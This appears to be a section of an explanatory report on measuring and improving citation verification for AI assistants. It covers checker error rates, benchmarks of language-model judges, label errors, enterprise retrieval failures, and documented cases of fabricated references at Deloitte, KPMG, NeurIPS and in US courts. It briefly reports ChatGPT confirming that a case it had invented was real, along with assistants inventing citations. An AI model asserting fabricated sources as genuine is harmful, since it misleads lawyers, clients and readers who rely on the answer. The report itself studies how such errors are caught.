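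The best protection is to measure completeness as well as citation quality, as ALCE does. For a test question about leaving the supply contract early, the company could list three facts that a good answer must include: 60 days' notice, a charge of 12% of remaining fees, and a waiver after three missed deliveries in a row. The answer "Notice is 90 days [A]" would still have perfect citation recall and precision but contain none of these facts. Someone who knows the contracts has to write these lists and update them after each amendment.

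## How accurate the checkers are

Most published figures for citation quality come from a checker, usually a language model, and checkers make mistakes too. To measure how many, researchers collect claims with their sources, have people label each claim as supported or unsupported, and compare the checker's verdicts with the labels. A false acceptance is an unsupported claim that the checker passes, such as the waiver after two missed deliveries. A false rejection is a supported claim that it refuses, such as the 12% exit charge. Each error has its own rate:

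> false acceptance rate = unsupported claims passed ÷ all unsupported claims
>
> false rejection rate = supported claims refused ÷ all supported claims

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported. A checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 20% of the others:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 90 | 100 |
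| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flagged claims are bad, so two flags in three are false alarms. The claims that pass are much safer than before, since only 10 of 730 are unsupported. Both results depend on how many bad claims there were to begin with. With the same two error rates:

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Claims flagged | Flags that are right | Passed claims that are unsupported |
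|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 550 | 82% | 11% |
| 100 | 270 | 33% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 207 | 4% | 0.1% |

A flag is therefore less likely to be correct as the assistant improves. If a company upgrades its assistant and the share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to 1%, about 96% of the flags will be false alarms, even with the same checker. Staff may then stop reading the flags.

Real data can resemble the middle row. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report results for a checker their company sells. One of their test sets, RAGTruth, has 16,371 labelled claims, 8% of them unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of those and wrongly rejected 15% of the others. By the same arithmetic, only about a third of the claims it rejected were unsupported, as were about 0.9% of the claims it passed.

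### Single scores

Studies usually combine the two error rates into one number. Plain accuracy is a poor choice when most claims are supported. The checker in the example is right about 810 of the 1,000 claims, but one that passes everything is right about 900. Three other measures are common:

> F1 = 2 × supported claims passed ÷ (all claims passed + all supported claims)
>
> Cohen's kappa = (agreement with the labels − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)
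>
> balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

The agreement expected by chance is what a checker would reach if it passed the same number of claims but picked them at random. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.68.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker in the example | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
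| A checker that passes everything | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |

F1 is also higher for the useless checker here, because it does not count the unsupported claims a checker catches. Some studies reduce this problem by using macro-F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. Kappa is low for the useless checker, but it also depends on the share of claims that are unsupported. The checker in the example would get a kappa of 0.70 if half the claims were unsupported and 0.07 if 1% were. Balanced accuracy does not change with that share, but none of these measures shows which error a checker makes more often, so a buyer needs both error rates.

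### PwC's test of eight judges

In July 2026, Leung, Lumer and colleagues at PwC published *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a test of language models as citation judges. They started with a long report on 25 topics, from Amtrak to black holes, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. They used 19 methods, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or linking to a real page on the wrong topic. This produced 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. Eight models judged whether each page was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the facts.

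One altered claim describes the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum of terms. The online textbook it cites is relevant but does not support the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

The table shows the results for factual support. The two error rates follow from the published F1, kappa and share of supported pairs:

| Judge | Relative cost | F1 | Kappa | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
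|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 19% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 18% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 45% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 37% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 32% | 3% |

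Cost did not predict accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 and cost 49 times as much as the cheapest judge, but the 95% intervals of all eight judges overlap. A paired comparison might still show differences between some of them, because they all judged the same claims. On relevance, the much cheaper GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 (0.91) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest (0.70).

The judges differ much more in the kinds of errors they make than in F1. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini have almost the same F1, but GPT-OSS-120B rejected nearly half of the supported claims, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted one in seven unsupported claims. GPT-OSS-120B is the better choice for checking the exit charge, where an error could cost $60,000. GPT-5.4-mini would waste less staff time when checking the supplier's phone number.

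The judges' average detection rate for planted errors ranged from about 86% for the subtlest kinds, such as half-truths and facts credited to the wrong person, to nearly 100% for claims turned into their opposite. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main fault is rejecting good citations. The judges did wrongly reject a larger share of supported pairs than they wrongly accepted of unsupported ones. But because only 115 pairs were supported, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each made more than twice as many false acceptances as false rejections.

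The test also differs from ordinary use because all the pairs come from one document and only 18.4% of them were supported. The group left about 40% of the claims unaltered, so more than half of those were probably unsupported too. Six models proposed the labels, which a human reviewer then checked. Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also tested as judges. Where the six disagreed and the reviewer had to decide, Opus's F1 on factual support fell from 0.75 to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.67 to 0.78. Opus's lead may therefore come partly from its role in labeling, though there were few disputed cases.

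### What strict judges do to a support rate

A strict judge makes citations look worse than they are. If *s* is the true share of citations that support their claims, a study will report:

> measured share = *s* × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *s*) × false acceptance rate

If 80% of an assistant's citations support their claims, a judge with Claude Opus 4.6's error rates would report 55%, and one with GPT-5.4-mini's would report 68%. Strict judging may therefore have lowered the support rates of 39% to 77% that PwC found for closed models in *Cited but Not Verified*. It is less likely to explain the gaps between those models, because a judge that is equally strict with all of them lowers every score without changing the order.

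Nobody can correct the published rates exactly, because error rates measured on a report full of planted mistakes may not hold for ordinary reports. A company can measure its own judge's error rates on a labelled sample and solve the formula for *s*, but the sample must contain many unsupported claims. If the judge misses 10 of 100 unsupported claims, its false acceptance rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about six points. If only a tenth of the assistant's claims are unsupported, the company may have to label 1,000 claims to find those 100.

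### Errors in the labels

Human labels can be wrong, and a test then counts a checker's correct answer as an error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched for such labels in 1,749 examples from 14 public datasets. Four language models judged every example. When a model disagreed with the human label, three further model judges assessed its reasoning. The researchers then inspected the 344 examples where the reasoning had passed all three judges.

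The model was wrong in only 68 of the 344 cases. Another 117 (6.7% of the full set) had a wrong label, and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depends on whether the reader knows that "United" and "Red Devils" are the same football club. Others depend on whether 1,000 is an acceptable rounding of 1,000.3, or on a key term with two meanings. The annotators initially agreed on only 52% of the cases.

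Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth, behind three larger general models it had beaten. The number of claims labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly, so some verdicts counted as false acceptances in older tests were probably correct.

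The procedure may favour large general models, because people checked only the labels that such a model had disputed. If the models shared an annotator's mistake, nobody would have found it. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that searched for errors, but they did rank similar ones. They also warn against applying their total of about 16% to the original datasets, because they had first removed over 40% of the examples and balanced the rest. Still, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) had found at least 6% of labels wrong in AggreFact, a collection of news summaries included in the same data.

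Small checkers still had trouble with claims that take several steps to verify. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex material, MiniCheck scored 59 out of 100, while OpenAI's o1 scored 75 when given nine worked examples. Adding multi-step examples to the training of another small model raised its score from 58.5 to 66. Checking an answer against an amendment that replaces "the period in clause 9" also takes several steps, so a company should test a small checker on amended contracts before relying on it.

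### AttributionBench and LLM-AggreFact

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is one of two collections from 2024 that shaped much of this work. It combines seven datasets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even with extra training for the task, GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%. Of over 300 errors GPT-3.5 made without that training, about two-thirds came from missing a detail or failing to draw an inference. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page while the model was given only an extract, so its answers may have been correct for the evidence it had. No scores for newer models seem to be available, so AttributionBench is mainly of historical interest.

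*MiniCheck* introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which is still in use. It averages balanced accuracy over 11 datasets, one of which was added after the original paper. In 2024, GPT-4 led with 75.3, and the best MiniCheck model scored 74.7. By 15 November 2026, the highest published average was 79.5, from the 27-billion-parameter model nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore matched it, with a 95% interval of about ±1 point. The top five published systems are within a point of each other, too close to rank reliably.

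The four-point gain is small for more than two years of rapid progress in AI, and bad labels are probably part of the reason. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, GPT-4 scored 59 in 2024, and the six leading systems now score between 59 and 61. Seo and colleagues examined 100 ExpertQA examples, 50 of them labelled unsupported. They found 14 ambiguous and ended up with only 29 unsupported claims, although LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes all the labels to expert annotators.

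An average score near 80 also leaves many errors. Averaged over the datasets, GauntletScore passed 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), all five detectors tested did worse on long sources, with F1 scores 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters. A 60-page contract is about 36 times that length, so the passages a company gives the checker can matter as much as the checker itself.

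### Tests of commercial checks

No research paper appears to have independently tested Google's, Microsoft's or Amazon's check. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared other detectors on six RAG applications, but its code is in a repository belonging to Cleanlab, which sells one of those detectors.

The nearest thing to an outside test concerns Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, work at another company, CustomGPT.ai. They compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The false rejection rates below follow from their published counts:

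| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| False acceptance rate | 23% | 14% |
| False rejection rate | 18% | 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

The difference in balanced accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference in false acceptances is statistically significant. Jev is far cheaper and raises fewer false alarms, while Astra accepts fewer bad claims. Do Rosario and Atef told Astra to answer with a single label, and on most claims it did no reasoning first, so it might do better with other instructions.

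They also simulated using Jev for the claims it classified with high confidence and Astra for the rest. This combination cost a third as much as Astra alone and was about as accurate, but it accepted 19% of the unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so Jev's probability helped little in choosing which claims to send.

### When models make the same mistakes

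A checker's measured error rate applies only to the kinds of errors it was tested on. If the assistant and the checker are similar models, the checker may miss the errors the assistant tends to make. A model that misreads "three missed deliveries in a row" while writing could misread it again while checking. Suppose the checker in the earlier example misses 30 of the assistant's 100 unsupported claims instead of 10. Three times as many unsupported claims would reach the reader, but the number of flags would fall only from 270 to 250, so the company would probably not notice.

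*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was the most accurate checker on a set of answers from Microsoft's New Bing, at about 85%. GPT-4 had also generated those answers. The paper warns that this could have biased the result but does not measure the effect. To measure it, a company has to label errors from its own assistant and compare checkers from different developers on them.

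Checkers from different developers can still make many of the same mistakes. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent. Some of the 66 may be mislabeled, but the overlap still limits how much a second checker helps. Jev accepted 24 of the 28 unsupported claims that Astra accepted. Requiring both models to accept a claim would catch four more unsupported claims than using Astra alone, but it would also wrongly reject 12 more supported ones.

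Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge short texts, mostly deciding whether one followed from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors on the main dataset was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

> effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

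By this calculation, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote beat the best single model by 0.2 points on the main dataset but did worse by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the main dataset, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the figures may be different for contracts.

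GauntletScore, which combines three models, had similar results. It scored about two points higher than either of the two cheaper models alone, but only 0.4 points higher than the third, a leading general model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, that 0.4-point difference could be due to chance. Combining the models mainly changed the balance of errors, producing fewer false rejections and more false acceptances than the third model alone.

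GauntletScore also has a simple rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. On the full test of 29,320 claims, Hobbs and Hinson found that this rule caught 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. That is too many wrong rejections for most text, but the rule may be worth using on a contract where the difference between two and three missed deliveries is $60,000.

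## Where verification fails in enterprise use

A checker can compare a claim with its source perfectly and still pass one that is wrong. The source may be out of date or badly scanned, the checker may never have received the document that settles the question, or no single document may settle it. A more accurate checker solves few of these problems, because most of them come from the documents and the search.

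### Superseded and conflicting documents

In the supply-contract example, the 90-day notice period passes the check because contract A supports it, even though amendment B has replaced it. Published reports contain similar errors. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by a company that sells a citation checker, examines a report on customer service by the consulting firm KPMG. The KPMG report's user numbers for Doctolib, a medical booking service, seem to date from 2022. The report also mentions a French railway app that a newer one replaced at about that time. An old web page could support either statement.

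Documents that are all in force can also conflict. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from 298 American tax documents issued by the federal government, California and New York. When several documents gave overlapping but slightly different guidance, the system sometimes declined to answer because none of them settled the question. Declining is sensible for tax, where federal and state rules apply side by side, but it would be wrong for the contract, where B overrides A.

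The tax system usually declines for a different reason. It calculates the cosine similarity between the question and the best passage it finds, and declines if the similarity is below a threshold. The similarity was above 0.55 for most questions that the documents could answer. Shanivendra treats the similarity as a sign of whether the evidence is sufficient, but like other search scores, it measures only relevance. The system would therefore answer "90 days" from A whether or not B exists.

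Shanivendra reports that the cited text fully supported the claim in 94.5% of cases and that 1.8% of claims had no evidence. The test had 55 questions, and these percentages match 52 and 1 of them, which would mean that the system answered every question. Yet Shanivendra also reports that 88% of the system's refusals were correct. The percentages may count claims instead of questions, or come from different samples. The test measured whether the documents supported the answers, but it didn't check whether later documents had replaced those documents.

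The most direct remedy is a record of which documents amend or replace others. Whenever the search returns a document that has been amended or replaced, the system would add the later document to the checker's input and tell the checker that it takes priority. Dates alone are a weaker guide, since a newer document may be a draft or concern a different site. There is little evidence for either remedy. The enterprise benchmark described next gives every item a date, but its main results do not show whether the dates helped.

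### Documents the system did not find

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI systems search business files. The Salesforce group used language models to generate 39,190 items, including chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes, for an artificial software company with 530 employees and 30 products. They then asked 815 questions that could be answered from the files, such as who had reviewed a product plan. The answer was often in a chat or meeting transcript rather than in the plan itself.

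The group varied how much searching the models had to do. The scores, out of 100, combine ratings of written answers with the accuracy of extracted names and links:

| What the model had to work with | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools for the whole company's files | 25 | 33 |
| Search tools for the right product's files only | 42 | 43 |
| All of that product's files, with no search | 77 | 39 |
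| Only the evidence needed for the answer | 86 | 62 |

Gemini did far better when it read all of the product's files than when it relied on search, so the search was missing evidence that the model could have used. GPT-4o did slightly worse with all the files than with search, probably because it handled long inputs badly. A company can therefore skip the search only if the relevant files fit in the model's input and the model can handle that much text. The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher than these 2025 models, but they still could not use a document they were not given.

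Part of the problem was shallow searching. The group examined 50 searches by GPT-4o and found that the model used only the general text search in 21 of them, although it also had tools for looking up people, customers and code changes. It also tended to rely on the first result. A supervised generation system that repeats the same kind of search for each claim will probably miss the same documents.

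Models also often failed to identify questions that the files could not answer. Choubey and colleagues added 699 such questions, and models with search tools identified between 6% and 64% of them. GPT-4o identified 89% when it had no documents, but only 25% when given passages from the best standard search. Joren and colleagues' study of sufficient context likewise found that retrieval made models less likely to decline to answer.

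Access rights complicate the remedy. Suppose the manager may read A, but only the legal department may read B. If the checker can read only what the manager can, it will pass the 90-day figure. If it can read everything and reports "contradicted by amendment B", it reveals a confidential document. A compromise is to withhold the claim and tell the manager to ask the legal department, without giving a reason. Even that message reveals something, so the company has to decide in advance which kinds of document may trigger it.

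### Tables, spreadsheets and scans

A search system that cuts a table into passages can separate a number from its column heading. If one table lists the exit charges for ten suppliers, a passage may contain "12%" without showing which supplier it applies to or that it is a charge. The tax system avoids this by turning each row into a sentence that repeats the headings, such as "For supplier X, the notice period is 60 days and the exit charge is 12% of remaining fees".

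Shanivendra did not test the system without this step, so the step's benefit is unknown. The system still failed on scanned forms with dense tables. The software that converts images to text sometimes distorted numbers or cut off footnotes, and the search then returned incomplete evidence. A checker cannot catch such errors if it reads the same converted text. If the scan of B shows "60 days" but the software reads "80 days", the assistant's answer of 80 days will match the converted text. A citation that opens the image of the original page at least lets the manager see the difference.

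Spreadsheets pose a further problem because the answer may not be written anywhere. A claim about total fees under a contract may depend on a formula or the sum of a column. The checker then needs a program to do the calculation, and the citation should point to the cells involved.

Lookup tools for structured records may help too. In the Salesforce benchmark, every standard search method scored 0 on questions about customers, even though the customer records were in the searchable text. With tools that could match customer numbers to names, GPT-4o scored 41. That gain accounts for more than four-fifths of GPT-4o's overall lead over the best standard method. GPT-4o could also search repeatedly in this version, so the lookup tools may not explain the whole gain. Two DeepSeek models with the same tools scored only about 6 on these questions.

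### Conclusions from several documents

Some true claims have no passage that supports them. One question in the Salesforce benchmark asks which product features employees discussed but never built. To answer it, a system has to list every feature mentioned in chats and meetings, then remove those that appear in the code changes. No source states the final list, even though each step may have a source.

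The models made mistakes even when given exactly the right evidence. Choubey and colleagues examined 50 questions on which Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored zero under these conditions. It had reasoned wrongly on 32, ignored part of the evidence on 16 and given no answer to 2. When asked which customer had the most active bugs, for example, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 counted reopened bugs but left out those never fixed. They also assumed that people discussing an earlier release had worked on it. A checker that looked for their names in the cited messages would find them and might pass the claim.

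Combining sources can also create a false claim. According to GPTZero, KPMG's report described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents to manage household appliances and car charging. The closest matching source is a press release about Verbund's investment in Qurrent, a Swedish startup that makes energy software for businesses. The claim seems to conflate the two companies and add the household details.

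The checker can avoid some of these errors if the assistant shows its steps. For the bug question, the assistant could list the open bugs for each customer, and the checker could verify every entry and the count. This works best when a database holds the complete list. With chats and meeting notes, the checker also has to confirm that the list is complete.

Verifying that something does not exist requires checking everywhere it could be. For "B does not change the exit charge", that means reading all of B, which is manageable, but for "No later amendment exists", it means searching every place where the company might keep one. The system should therefore state what it searched, for example "No later amendment in the contracts archive on 5 December 2026". The manager can then see that the search did not cover the purchasing department's email. The narrower statement is easier to verify, but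 someone still has to decide whether the search was wide enough.

### Specialist wording

In many technical standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a source reads "The supplier shall waive the exit charge after three missed deliveries in a row", an answer that changes "shall" to "should" turns a requirement into a recommendation. The rest of the sentence is identical, so a general-purpose checker may accept the change.

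Text matching does not handle this well either. The sentence in A has ten five-word sequences, three of which include "shall". A copy that replaces "shall" with "should" would therefore score 0.7 in the overlap test that Kabra and colleagues used at Bloomberg. Their software would cut out the altered part, including the only word that shows whether the waiver is compulsory.

A source may also use the same word as the claim but mean something different. KPMG's report cited a Microsoft article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN for a claim about AI agents. GPTZero found that the "agents" in the article were human staff. Text matching and quick reviews can easily miss this kind of error because the word appears in both the source and the claim.

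Contracts often define their own terms, so the checker should receive the definitions along with the clause. A company can also write rules that flag any change between "shall", "should" and "may". Such rules need testing, because simple ones can raise many false alarms, as GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers did. Shanivendra recommends searching the original text instead of model-written summaries, because a summary may drop a qualifier before the checker sees it. The tax study compared the two approaches by argument, without testing them.

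### Legal research

Law is the best-documented field because courts publish their decisions and lawyers have to cite them. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in roughly 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval helped, but the tools still fell well short of marketing that had promised to avoid or eliminate such errors.

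The vendors disputed the Stanford result. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of question customers ask. The Stanford test set included questions with false premises, which probably made it harder than ordinary use. LexisNexis said its promise covered linked citations, not whole answers, which is a much narrower claim. The tools have changed since 2024, so the figures are out of date.

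A real, accurately quoted case can still be the wrong authority. In the study, the LexisNexis tool was asked about the legal test for abortion restrictions and gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision. The case did set that standard, but the Court overruled it in 2022. A support check would still pass the answer because the cited source supports it, as with the 90-day notice period.

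A case can also be wrong to cite because it comes from a state whose law does not apply or because a higher court has reversed it. The quoted passage may come from a dissenting judge, or it may be a remark that was not needed for the decision and does not bind later courts. The quotation matches the source in all of these situations, but whether it can be relied on depends on who wrote it, where, and what happened afterwards.

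Lawyers can look up a case in a citator, such as Shepard's or KeyCite, which records how later courts have treated it and warns if one has overruled it. Most companies have no such tool for their contracts. A checker can consult a citator for every cited case, but it still has to determine whether a warning concerns the point at issue, since a court may reject one part of a decision and leave the rest in force.

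Later results are better. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a legal research report comparing three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. The specialist tools scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their authorities. The scores are not comparable with the Stanford figures because the questions, grading and products differ, and Vals AI did not test any LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters products. They suggest that a tool can outperform the average lawyer and still give many answers that a lawyer has to correct.

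### False references that reached publication

When false references reach publication, either a check failed or nobody checked. The remedy depends on which happened, since a better checker does not help an organisation that skips the check.

Deloitte's report for the Australian government is the clearest documented case of a failed check. In December 2024, the employment department hired the firm to review the computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist sent the department an academic's complaint, which the department later released with its letters to the firm (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). Two books and an article in the references did not appear to exist. A fourth reference gave a real article the wrong title and, according to the complaint, the report cited it for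 a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument. Paoli (2025) reported that the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter dated 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. Shortly before delivery, the team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a second letter, dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters suggest that people checked the text but did not follow the firm's own rules for doing so. Neither letter mentions a separate program that checked the references.

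The team had given the AI its complete source list along with the draft citations. A simple program could have compared the finished references with that list and flagged every new or altered title, without judging what any source meant. This check would not have caught the misuse of the real article.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but not for these publishing tasks. It complained that the firm had apologised for the errors without disclosing that AI had caused them, and asked it to return the final payment of A$97,587. CFO Dive confirmed a refund of over A$97,000, about 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a full review, and the firm issued a corrected report with the same findings and recommendations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the *Targeted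 Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

Academic reviewers have missed false references too. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had analysed more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 of them. Each of those 53 papers had passed at least three reviewers. Reviewers mainly judge the research and may never look up the references, so their approval is weak evidence that anyone checked them.

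KPMG's case is less clear. The firm published its report on AI agents in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had disputed KPMG's claims about them. The International Accounting Bulletin adds that the *Financial Times* verified the passages that GPTZero had flagged.

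GPTZero judged only five of the report's 45 references accurate. Another 28 seemed to point to real sources but had wrong titles or other faulty details, and 12 were too vague to trace. It also assessed whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims attached to them. Counting its two sets of verdicts together gives this result:

| Reference | Source supports the claim | Partly | Does not |
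|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Counted as a hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small and come from a company that sells a checker, but they show that a reference check and a support check catch different errors. Only one of the five accurate references led to a source that fully supported the claim. Six of the 16 that GPTZero counted as hallucinations did so, despite their faulty details. A program that only looked up titles would have rejected those six and passed four claims that lacked full support.

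GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the references, claims or sources, but it has no direct evidence. According to Constantin, KPMG's guidelines require people to check sources, and the firm is investigating. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the AI system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed. It is therefore unknown whether a check failed or never took place.

The false claims had spread by the time KPMG withdrew the report. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. Any system that checks claims against the web, as Ceramic's did, risks treating such claims as verified. A search for evidence that a railway uses AI agents could have returned KPMG's report, and the checker could have correctly found that the report supports the claim.

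PwC, whose researchers ran two of the citation tests described earlier, has had similar problems. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes PwC reports from 2024 to 2026 that contain invented citations and footnotes. TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* notes that the *Financial Times* and other publications confirmed the errors.

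Court cases give the best view of what people did, because judges demand explanations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer filed decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had checked one of them by asking ChatGPT itself whether the case was real, and it replied that it was. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, one lawyer used AI tools, including commercial legal products, to prepare an outline, and colleagues at a second firm put its contents into a brief. Nobody verified the citations, although the lawyers had access to a good legal database. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The firms had to pay about $31,000.

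Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors in court filings. It had passed 500 cases by late 2025 and was growing by two or three a day. At that rate, it would have gone well past 1,000 during 2026. The errors include invented decisions, false quotations and misrepresented cases, and many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. The database cannot show how common these errors are, because nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many errors courts miss.

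### What checking costs

Software is now the cheapest part of checking. Suppose the earlier example, with 1,000 claims and 270 flags, covers one day. At the prices reported for Jev and GPT-6 Astra, checking all the claims would cost between five cents and nine dollars. If a person needs four minutes to review each flag, about as long as trained annotators needed to assess a search engine's answer, reviewing them all would take 18 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost $1,080, two-thirds of it spent on false alarms.

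Verification also makes users wait, because each new search, second opinion or rewritten answer adds a step. The tax system, for example, has to rewrite an answer if a paragraph lacks a properly formatted citation. Kabra and colleagues list strict limits on real-time model calls among the constraints companies face. A company can show the answer immediately and add the flags later, but a manager may have replied to the supplier by then. Human review can take hours, which rules it out for most everyday questions.

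These costs give a company a reason to check less. Suppose it switches to a more lenient checker, which catches 80% of unsupported claims instead of 90% and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones instead of 20%. Daily flags fall from 270 to 170, which saves $400, but 20 unsupported claims reach readers instead of 10. The change saves money overall only if the extra errors cost less than $40 each on average. The saving shows up in the budget at once, while a wrong answer about the waiver may go unnoticed until the supplier demands its $60,000. A manager who has to cut costs this quarter may therefore choose the lenient checker even if it loses money over time.

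For a published report, a full check of the references is usually feasible. Even at 20 minutes each, KPMG's 45 references would have taken 15 hours. But people can check the final references only when the rest of the work is finished, so every hour of checking delays delivery. Deloitte's team gave its citations to the AI tools at that stage and treated the job as formatting.
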